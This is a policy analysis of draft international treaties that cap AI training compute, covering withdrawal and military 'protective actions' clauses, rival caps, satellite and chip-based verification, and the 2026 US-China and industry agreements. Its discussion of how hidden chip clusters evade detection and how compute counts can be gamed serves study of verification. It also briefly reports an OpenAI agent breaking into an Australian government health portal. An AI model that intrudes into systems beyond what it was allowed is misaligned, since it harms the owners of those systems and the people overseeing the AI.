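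A government may legally agree to such a rule in advance, because the Vienna Convention protects states that decline an amendment unless the treaty provides otherwise. If Brazil joined, it would accept both the current articles and whatever the United States and China later replaced them with. The two could require Brazil to register single chips while exempting their own armed forces. Amendments to the UN Charter also bind members that vote against them, but two-thirds of the members must ratify them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

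Legislatures in the two leading countries might object too. Read literally, the draft would let the American member of the Council agree to a new article without returning to the Senate. The Senate would probably insist on approving amendments before that member voted, which would make the process slower but more legitimate.

The two countries need to be able to change the technical limits quickly, but they do not need the power to rewrite other countries' duties to do so. The treaty could let the Council set the limits and require broad consent to amend the main text. Countries that distrusted the Council would then have less reason to stay out of the treaty and less need for a way to leave it.

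### Leaving the agreement

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. The drafters suggest elsewhere that the world might lift the limits after safety researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree that their methods work, but the articles contain no such condition. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the cap indefinitely by refusing to raise it.

As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the draft does not require it to say what the events were.

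A withdrawing party must give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it must help the other parties confirm that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips abroad to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them.

The drafters found no close precedent for requiring a country to disarm when it withdraws. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, disarm after they join. The drafters want to stop a country from leaving with its chips and racing ahead in AI, because its rivals might then leave as well.

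A country with few chips could realistically use its right to leave the treaty. South Korea, however, might first have to export or destroy the equipment in most of its modern chip factories, because the draft counts phone chips as advanced. To leave, the United States would have to dismantle its AI data centres, including military ones, while Chinese officials watched. Withdrawal would end either country's membership but would not allow it to resume the AI development that the treaty forbids.

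The heavy penalty for leaving could encourage cheating. A government that changed its mind would lose all its large clusters if it left lawfully, but might lose nothing if it started a secret project and nobody found out. Finke argues that states' views of AI are likely to change quickly, and that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The drafters could fairly reply that an easy exit would be just as dangerous, because a country could then leave and openly run the project it would otherwise have to hide.

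The clause also has a gap, because the party must disarm during the year of notice but the draft does not make its exit depend on having done so. A state could keep its chips for those 12 months, in breach of the treaty, and then claim to have left. Making the exit take effect only when inspectors have certified the disarmament would close the gap in the text, though a powerful country might ignore the requirement. Such disputes can arise even under established treaties. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

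The drafters discuss stronger measures but leave them out of the treaty. The United States and China could fit each other's clusters with switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's chips, or keep their main data centres in third countries. A switch would make it pointless to leave the treaty and race ahead, without the need for bombing, but it would also let a hostile government or a skilled hacker destroy a rival's AI industry.

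### Protective actions and the UN Charter

Article XII continues to apply to a state after it leaves the treaty. If a party has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to start, it may take "protective actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publicly explain the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will end. The party may not annex territory or try to change the government.

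The Council reviews an action only afterwards, so the United States would need China's vote to inspect a suspected Chinese site but nobody's permission to attack it. Inspection should come first, because it could show that an attack was unnecessary. Under the draft's presumption about oversized runs, evidence that someone had run a computation over the limit could be enough to start a war. Requiring states to request an inspection before attacking, and counting a refusal as evidence, would reduce that risk.

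The clause fits poorly with the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force against other states. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and, under Article 51, self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the danger might be months away or never arrive. The drafters reply that self-defence may have to start earlier because superintelligence could act too quickly for states to wait, but that would be a large extension of the law.

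The MIRI draft cites precedents such as Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but not that such attacks are lawful. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter.

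Parties could argue that joining the treaty meant consenting to protective actions. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can give such consent years in advance, especially if it objects at the time of the action. A state that never joined has not consented, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it, and lawyers widely consider the ban on aggression to be such a rule. An opponent could therefore use Article XII to argue that the whole treaty is void.

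The drafters chose to be explicit because they think the threat of force is central to deterring a rogue project. They also argue that states might use force anyway, and that written conditions could at least restrain them. MIRI says the agreement as a whole is meant to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments alternatives. Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

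That comparison works best for a small country outside the agreement, where the coalition could ask the Security Council for authority to act. The United States and China can each veto Council resolutions, so the Council could not authorize action against either of them for breaking the treaty. The parties also promise not to retaliate against a proper protective action, but neither nuclear power could launch an air strike on the other's territory and count on it to keep that promise.

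## Rival compute-cap drafts and how low a limit can be enforced

MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations is among the lowest proposed. Other drafts set caps as high as 10²⁷, a thousand times more, and some would let a joint international laboratory exceed the cap. A lower cap is harder for inspectors to enforce because breaking it takes fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

### Two treaties from 2023

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. One of them, Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models with more than 10²³ operations, and would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter from the same year, similarly asked for a threshold that falls over time,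 a shared safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, access to models within safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, contains fourteen articles. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ operations, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴, states would have to ban AI systems.

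This threshold is the same as MIRI's, but MIRI's draft leaves existing models legal, while this ban covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as building them. Many existing models, including some that anyone can download, are above 10²⁴, so a state that joined now would have to order its companies to withdraw most of their best products and its citizens to delete their downloaded copies.

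The lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is also very low. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 reaches it in twelve days, which costs about $560 if the chip rents for $2 an hour. A student who trained a small model on one rented chip could therefore need an outside auditor.

The definitions have a loophole in the other direction. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a company could argue that its largest run contained almost no FLOP. MIRI's counting rule closes this loophole.

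Unlike the MIRI articles, Miotti's draft would let a future international agency lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. But a separate clause bans human-level AI however little computation it takes, and the text has no provision for lifting that ban along with the cap. States would also have to practise stopping a training run or cutting off public access to a model in an emergency, a requirement that any treaty could easily adopt.

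### Audits in place of a fixed ban

Scholefield and colleagues would use the threshold to trigger audits, but they give no number. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in Britain, the United States and several other countries, would set and revise it. The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause.

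This treaty would let a developer with a harmless large model continue working, so it would cost industry less than any fixed cap. Its weak point is the testing. The UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might cause harm. Tests can also overstate danger, since a model that passes a test of biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

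Many results will therefore be unclear, and the outcome will depend on who bears the burden of proof. The draft is inconsistent on this point. It calls for the institutes to "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but it requires a pause only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. A treaty would have to settle on one. If the burden fell on the institutes, developers could continue in most of the unclear cases.

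National loyalties add to the difficulty. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own jurisdiction, so other states would have to accept its results. American and Chinese institutes would each judge their own country's models, knowing that a finding of unacceptable risk would halt a leading domestic company. Letting a foreign institute observe the tests under managed access would help, though both governments would worry about espionage.

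### Caps of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips with a register of chips and controls on their sale. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as an initial ceiling, though in one passage crossing it only brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the ceiling as a strict cap.

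*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in Miotti's 2023 treaty. Below the cap it relies on licences. A briefing by the campaign group ControlAI lists separate licences for developers who train above 10²⁵ operations, data centres and cloud providers whose chips exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and companies that build applications.

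Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also proposes a cap of 10²⁷, with reporting from 10²⁵. The cap was above every model trained when he wrote, so no company would have had to stop anything immediately. It is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he concedes that a limit this high is unlikely to prevent a general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For systems below the cap, he relies on safety approvals and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if the developer was not careless.

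The first table gives the limits, and the second gives the other main clauses of the drafts that set out those clauses most fully. "Blank" means the draft has no rule.

| Draft | Extra duties or restrictions above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 10²³, joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes decide | No number; pause after a bad audit |
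| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Blank | 10²⁵ |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scholefield and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered bodies | Civilian and military developers, owners and users | Public and private developers, including armies; cloud providers | Chipmakers, chip owners and cloud customers | Developers, companies that host models, chipmakers |
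| Exemptions from the limit | None | None | Operators with authorisation | None |
| Inspectors | Independent evaluators, under rules still to be negotiated | Safety institutes and private auditors, perhaps an international body | An international body, with chips that count their own work | Chips that report to their maker and an international agency |
| Duration and exit | No end date; six months' notice to leave | Blank | "Temporary" pause | Until states agree to lift the cap; exit blank |
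| Changing the number | Yearly review, but no voting rule | Safety institutes | Expert panel | International agency can lower or raise it |

The missing provisions matter most where the parties would disagree. Under Miotti's draft, states would meet in Geneva every year to review the cap, but the draft sets no voting rule. The Vienna Convention's default would therefore apply, and a state that declined a lower cap could keep the old one. The treaty would also take effect sixty days after the second ratification, so any two states could bring it into force between themselves while the United States and China stayed out and continued training.

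### Whether a joint laboratory may exceed the cap

Bilge's treaty would reserve larger models for a joint laboratory, and in a separate paper Miotti and Wasil propose a "Multinational AGI Consortium" to work above 10²⁴. Supporters hope a shared project would give governments a reason to sign, attract good engineers to the treaty's institutions and make progress on controlling advanced AI. If the cap held for decades, someone would also have to work out when it was safe to lift it.

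Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption. The argument against it is that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether a company or an international body trained it. If experts are instead confident that a larger model would be safe, governments will ask why their own hospitals and armies cannot have one.

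A joint laboratory is a sensible answer to rivalry, since no member would fear that another was getting ahead in secret. It does far less to prevent loss of control, though it would replace several hurried projects with one that has no competitor. It would also train scientists from every member state in methods they could take home if the treaty collapsed.

Bilge's second limit is a reasonable compromise, because it stops even the joint laboratory at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations but lets it do research at up to 250 times the ordinary cap. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that uses levels of risk instead of numbers. It would assign models above a "tolerable" risk to a joint laboratory and ban those above an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards exist. Risk is closer to what people care about, but inspectors could not measure it.

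Miotti's treaty text is unclear about whether the future agency could build "highly powerful" AI systems. It gives the agency the task of researching them but contains no exemption. Since every State Party promises to forbid such systems, both civilian and military, the agency would have nowhere to build one.

### What a speed cap adds

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay limit speed as well as total operations. *A Narrow Path* has a ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's is 10²⁰, about 100,000. Dividing the training cap by the speed gives the shortest time in which anyone could reach it:

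10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years

10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days

A developer that decided to break the training cap would need more than three years at full speed under the lower ceiling, and about four months under the higher one. Inspectors would have the same amount of time to notice, so under the higher ceiling they would need to be on site or receive continuous data. At 50% utilisation both times double.

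Each plan also lets owners run small clusters without a licence or a report. The next table shows how long the largest of these clusters would take to reach each limit, with MIRI's 16 chips for comparison.

| Draft | Largest cluster free of these duties | Time to the lower limit | Time to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | 116 days | 32 years |
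| MIRI | 16 H100s | 7 days | 2 years |

In theory, the drafts with high caps have the most room for error. An owner of 100 chips could ignore *A Narrow Path* completely without coming near its ban. That margin disappears if several clusters work on one model, and engineers are getting better at combining them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research in which Google DeepMind trained a model over connections about a hundredth as fast as earlier methods needed, with similar results. A speed cap therefore has to apply to everything working on the same job, as MIRI's definition of a cluster does.

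Unlike a training cap, Aguirre's speed cap also applies to finished models, but it would not slow them much. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations to produce one token, so a system running at the 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit could write 50 million tokens a second, enough for five million copies that each write ten. Aguirre wants to stop an AI from thinking vastly faster than its overseers, and the cap looks high for that purpose. The drafters would also have to decide whether a company that serves millions of unconnected customers is running one system or millions.

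### Three things a regime has to do

Any of these limits is only as good as the inspectors' ability to find the chips that could break it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals on this point, including those of MIRI, Aguirre, Al Ramiah and colleagues and *A Narrow Path*. The other four concentrate on verification and set no limit. Their starting principle is that the treaty body must control every set of chips large enough to violate the agreement. This divides the work into three tasks:

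- stopping chips in monitored sites from doing forbidden work
- making sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

They expect that governments could manage the monitored sites even under a very low cap. Inspectors, cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work would catch most violations, and if doubts remained, an operator could cut power to the whole building. A lower cap would cover more sites and cost more, but it wouldn't make each chip harder to monitor.

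Chips could help enforce a limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a chip performs a set number of operations and then slows down or stops until an authority issues a new licence. They think engineers could add a basic version to existing chips within a year through a software update, though a well-funded government might break it.

A budget for each chip does not by itself limit a training run. An H100 can perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in a month, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would use some 3,900 monthly licences. If twenty companies held those licences, the authority might not realise that they were working on one model. One proposed remedy is for each chip to pass on a "receipt" with its results, so that the receipts add up to the computation used to produce the finished model.

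Governments could also control the supply of new chips, because so few companies can make them, and in the worst case could halt production. Secret factories may become practical if the cap falls so low that someone could exceed it with simpler chips, but a chip factory is much bigger and easier to notice than the cluster it supplies.

Finding undeclared chips is the task that fails first, yet by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues include any measure for it. The MIRI draft includes satellites, aircraft, power records, interviews and whistleblowers. Aguirre's reliance on a handful of chip companies would control future chips but would not find a warehouse of old ones.

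### Where detection breaks down

Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to locate sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly three million. It looked only for large sites, so a government with more staff and secret sources would find more. Tracing owners is easier than finding buildings. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

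Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

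Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough that analysts could check them one by one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States use similar amounts of power.

MIRI's draft lets owners keep 16 H100s undeclared. Those chips draw about 16 kilowatts, no more than a couple of home chargers for electric cars. The smallest cluster that satellites reliably find is more than 600 times larger. A million unexplained chips would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16.

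The figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government actively conceals one, outsiders cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though clusters at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 10-megawatt line comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Informers could also reveal a site that satellites miss, although a small site has fewer employees who might talk.

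The table combines the detection limit with each proposed cap to show how much harder some caps are to enforce than others. It again uses MIRI's assumed speed for an H100.

| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | 12 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 800 | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 3.2 years |

A site just too small for satellites to detect could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. A hidden cluster could therefore break any cap below that within a year without satellites detecting it. Only the two caps of 10²⁷ are higher.

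A low cap still stops everyone who obeys the law or is too visible to break it, including today's leading laboratories, so 10²⁷ is not necessarily the safer number. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips can do the same amount of training under either treaty, but MIRI's would make that training a crime, whereas Aguirre's would let any company do it openly.

The main disadvantage of a low cap is that it weakens trust between the parties, because it makes cheating more rewarding as well as easier. If everyone else stays below 10²⁴ operations, a government that secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ uses at least 300 times as much computation as its rivals. Under a cap of 10²⁷, the same run would give it no advantage, since its rivals could lawfully use three times as much. MIRI would add other measures to the cap, such as monitoring researchers and protecting whistleblowers, so that a secret project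 would have to hide its people as well as its chips.

### How long a fixed number lasts

A fixed cap allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the low end of the 2026 estimates, it falls 27-fold in three years. A cap of 10²⁷ operations would then allow models as capable as those that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations at the start.

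Keeping the cap's original effect would mean cutting it by the same factor, which makes it harder to enforce:

| Original cap | Cap with the same effect after three years | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²² | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 12 |
| 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |

If the cap were reduced threefold each year, even the highest proposed cap would fall below what satellites can detect soon after the treaty's first anniversary. With the twentyfold yearly reduction that MIRI forecast in 2025, this would happen in about five months, and after three years four chips could exceed the adjusted cap within a year. That forecast may be too high for a world under a treaty, but even a threefold yearly reduction is too fast for a limit that is enforced by spotting buildings.

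The 20-year moratorium is the most vulnerable to algorithmic progress. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan, describes the moratorium as breathing space for developing safe AI. If the threefold annual rate continued for 20 years, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁷ to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which an H100 can perform in five minutes. Progress will surely slow before then. But unless the treaty also slows research, as MIRI's would, nobody can plan two decades of safety around a cap that has to keep falling.

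As chips improve, a building of the same size and power use can do more training, so more computation can escape detection by satellite. Aguirre notes that his reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips.

The agency in Aguirre's *Appendixes* can lower the cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers can offer something like a proof of safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel use a broad set of tests and lower the cap when a model matches the previous best score with less computation. The panel would leave a wide margin because the tests are imprecise.

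That method relies on existing models and does not require anyone to predict which ability will prove dangerous. But it gives developers a reason to hide their progress, since a company that reports a more efficient training method lowers the limit on its own next model. Inspectors would need to see the training code and measure its efficiency themselves.

### Computation that a simple count misses

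Algorithms are only one reason the number may be misleading. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that better training data can also reduce the total computation a developer needs. Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training a model and running it. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer uses some of the attempts to adjust the model's parameters. Most of the computation may go into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference.

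Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10²⁴. The developer then has it write 20 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, and trains on a tenth of them:

| What the treaty counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Initial training only | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Initial training and later adjustments | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
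| All of that and the attempts | 1.12 × 10²⁵ |

The developer has broken a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the treaty counts the attempts. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether thresholds should include computation after the initial training, and leave the question to the safety institutes.

Aguirre's *Appendixes* give the most complete rule for what to count, which is every computation that could have changed a given output. This includes data preparation, fine-tuning, the inference that produced the output, and the larger model behind a distilled one. The European Commission leaves out that larger model.

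His rule also has gaps. It stops counting wherever a person has significantly changed the input, and it ignores trial models that a person chose to discard. A company could train twenty models, have an employee pick the best, and report a twentieth of the computation. It could also pay people to edit machine-written data and argue that the edits were significant. Counting all computation regardless of human involvement would be simpler to enforce, but it would count honest failures against a developer's limit.

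No method of counting computation helps if long reasoning by a small model can replace a large training run, but Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that it can do so only in part. If that changed, the parties could lower the speed cap on running models, though the lower cap would apply to hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. Aguirre accepts that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure, and that governments would then need rules based on what a system can do. Those rules would depend on the tests that the UK's institute says cannot certify a model as safe.

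## What the AI agreements and proposals of 2026 leave unspecified

Researchers and campaigners wrote the drafts that cap training runs, and no government has adopted any of them. The agreements that governments and companies reached in the autumn of 2026 are much shorter. The table compares four of them with a longer, older treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states.

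| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Inspections | Duration and exit | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No activity | Six US companies, voluntarily | Auditors that work with the companies | None stated | Companies meet to set standards |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Nothing | Two governments, politically | None | None stated | Further talks |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Major operations launched without a human | Two governments, politically | None announced | None announced | None announced |
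| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nothing | Nobody | None yet | Open to more signatures | No procedure |
| Council of Europe convention | No activity outright | States that ratify it | National oversight bodies only | No end date; about three months' notice | Every party must accept |

### Six companies and their auditors

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the government to use it, so the title refers to AI in general and not to the superhuman systems that the MIRI draft would ban. Treaty drafters who write "superintelligence" therefore risk being misread, because in the American government's usage a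 ban on it would cover all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems. An internal team, and then an independent outside auditor, check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

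None of those four commitments depends on the size of a training run. They begin during training, earlier than pre-release testing, but a company that monitors a run of 10²⁷ operations has kept its promise however capable the resulting model is.

The outside audit is the closest thing to an inspection, but it falls far short of one. The accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit points out, and it has no penalties. Auditors report to the company's own board, whereas inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention report to an organisation of governments. A rival government would have little reason to believe a clean audit report that it could not see.

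The White House and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report quoting the White House statement. They must also publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls.

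The auditors will therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. That is tolerable for a first attempt, since auditors can help write the standards. In a treaty, the standards would have to come first, because a state accused of a violation could otherwise reply that there was no agreed method for detecting violations.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Senator Mark Warner called him unserious about AI's risks. The best argument for the accord is that it was quick to agree. Six competitors accepted the same four duties in one afternoon, whereas Congress took about eighteen months after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force to pass a law implementing it. The accord could also be a first draft of a statute, since its text includes the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

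Nvidia's signature could have been the most useful one for limiting computation, because its sales records would show who bought most of the world's AI chips. But the accord treats Nvidia as a developer of models, and none of the four commitments mentions chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they named the talks and added a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing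 models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Without an agreed definition, if an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to report it, how soon, and how much to reveal about the model. New START avoided such decisions by listing the events each side had to report and setting a deadline for each. An incident channel with a similar list and a deadline of perhaps 24 hours would be worth having even without a cap on training.

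The channel could later carry the routine messages of a compute treaty, such as a notice that monitoring equipment at a data centre had failed. That would help, because officials would already know whom to call. But the channel is hardly evidence that either side wants a cap. Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

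Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, but he described it in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

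A rule about military decisions is very different from a rule about major operations. A drone that picks its own target has made a military decision, but few generals would call one drone strike a major operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what level of human involvement would be enough or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard under any definition, because an outside observer couldn't distinguish an officer who approves every recommendation in half a second from one who thinks about it.

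Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier he had told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible if he objects to a UN agency but not to a deal between two countries. In that case, his administration would be more likely to accept the two-member council in the MIRI draft than the fifteen-member council in its earlier version.

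The United States did restrict computation that month, but on its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, and China objected. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200. Trump added that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, more American-owned chips would be in one jurisdiction, and a later treaty body could check the register of them more easily. The export rules, however, reduce trust, because China has no equivalent right to limit American computation and would want something in return for accepting the rules in a treaty.

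### A call from countries outside the race

Leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission published a joint statement on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

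The word "mandatory" has no force here because the demand is addressed to companies, which cannot make a test compulsory for their competitors. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, creates no agency and gives no figure for the threshold that would trigger a meeting. Even with a precise threshold, states would meet only after a model had crossed it, if the process worked as described, whereas a cap on computation applies before the model exists.

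The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. A treaty could not work without them, but their absence does less harm to a statement meant to build support. The Netherlands, whose participation a compute treaty would need because it is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, did sign. If the signatories wanted to go beyond a statement, they could begin with a register of ASML's machines.

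Another forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July for its first session (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). A year earlier, China's Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. He said it would share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and align national rules, but the proposal included no cap on training and no inspectors. The organization could attract governments that fear being shut out of the technology, and a low cap would increase that fear.

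### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) is a formal treaty with clauses on entry into force, amendment and withdrawal. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind them. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

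A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it can either apply the same articles or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Two parties could therefore treat the same laboratory differently without either breaking the convention. This flexibility made it easier for governments that dislike regulating business to sign. It would defeat a compute treaty, because a laboratory could move its training to the party with the mildest measures.

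The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training runs, the main activity a compute treaty would regulate, fall almost entirely within that exemption, so the convention begins to apply at about the time training ends.

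These are sensible choices for a treaty about how courts, police forces and employers use AI. Only one article of the convention points towards prohibition. It requires each party to consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to that party. Parties report to a regular conference and set up their own independent oversight, but the convention gives foreign inspectors no right to enter any site.

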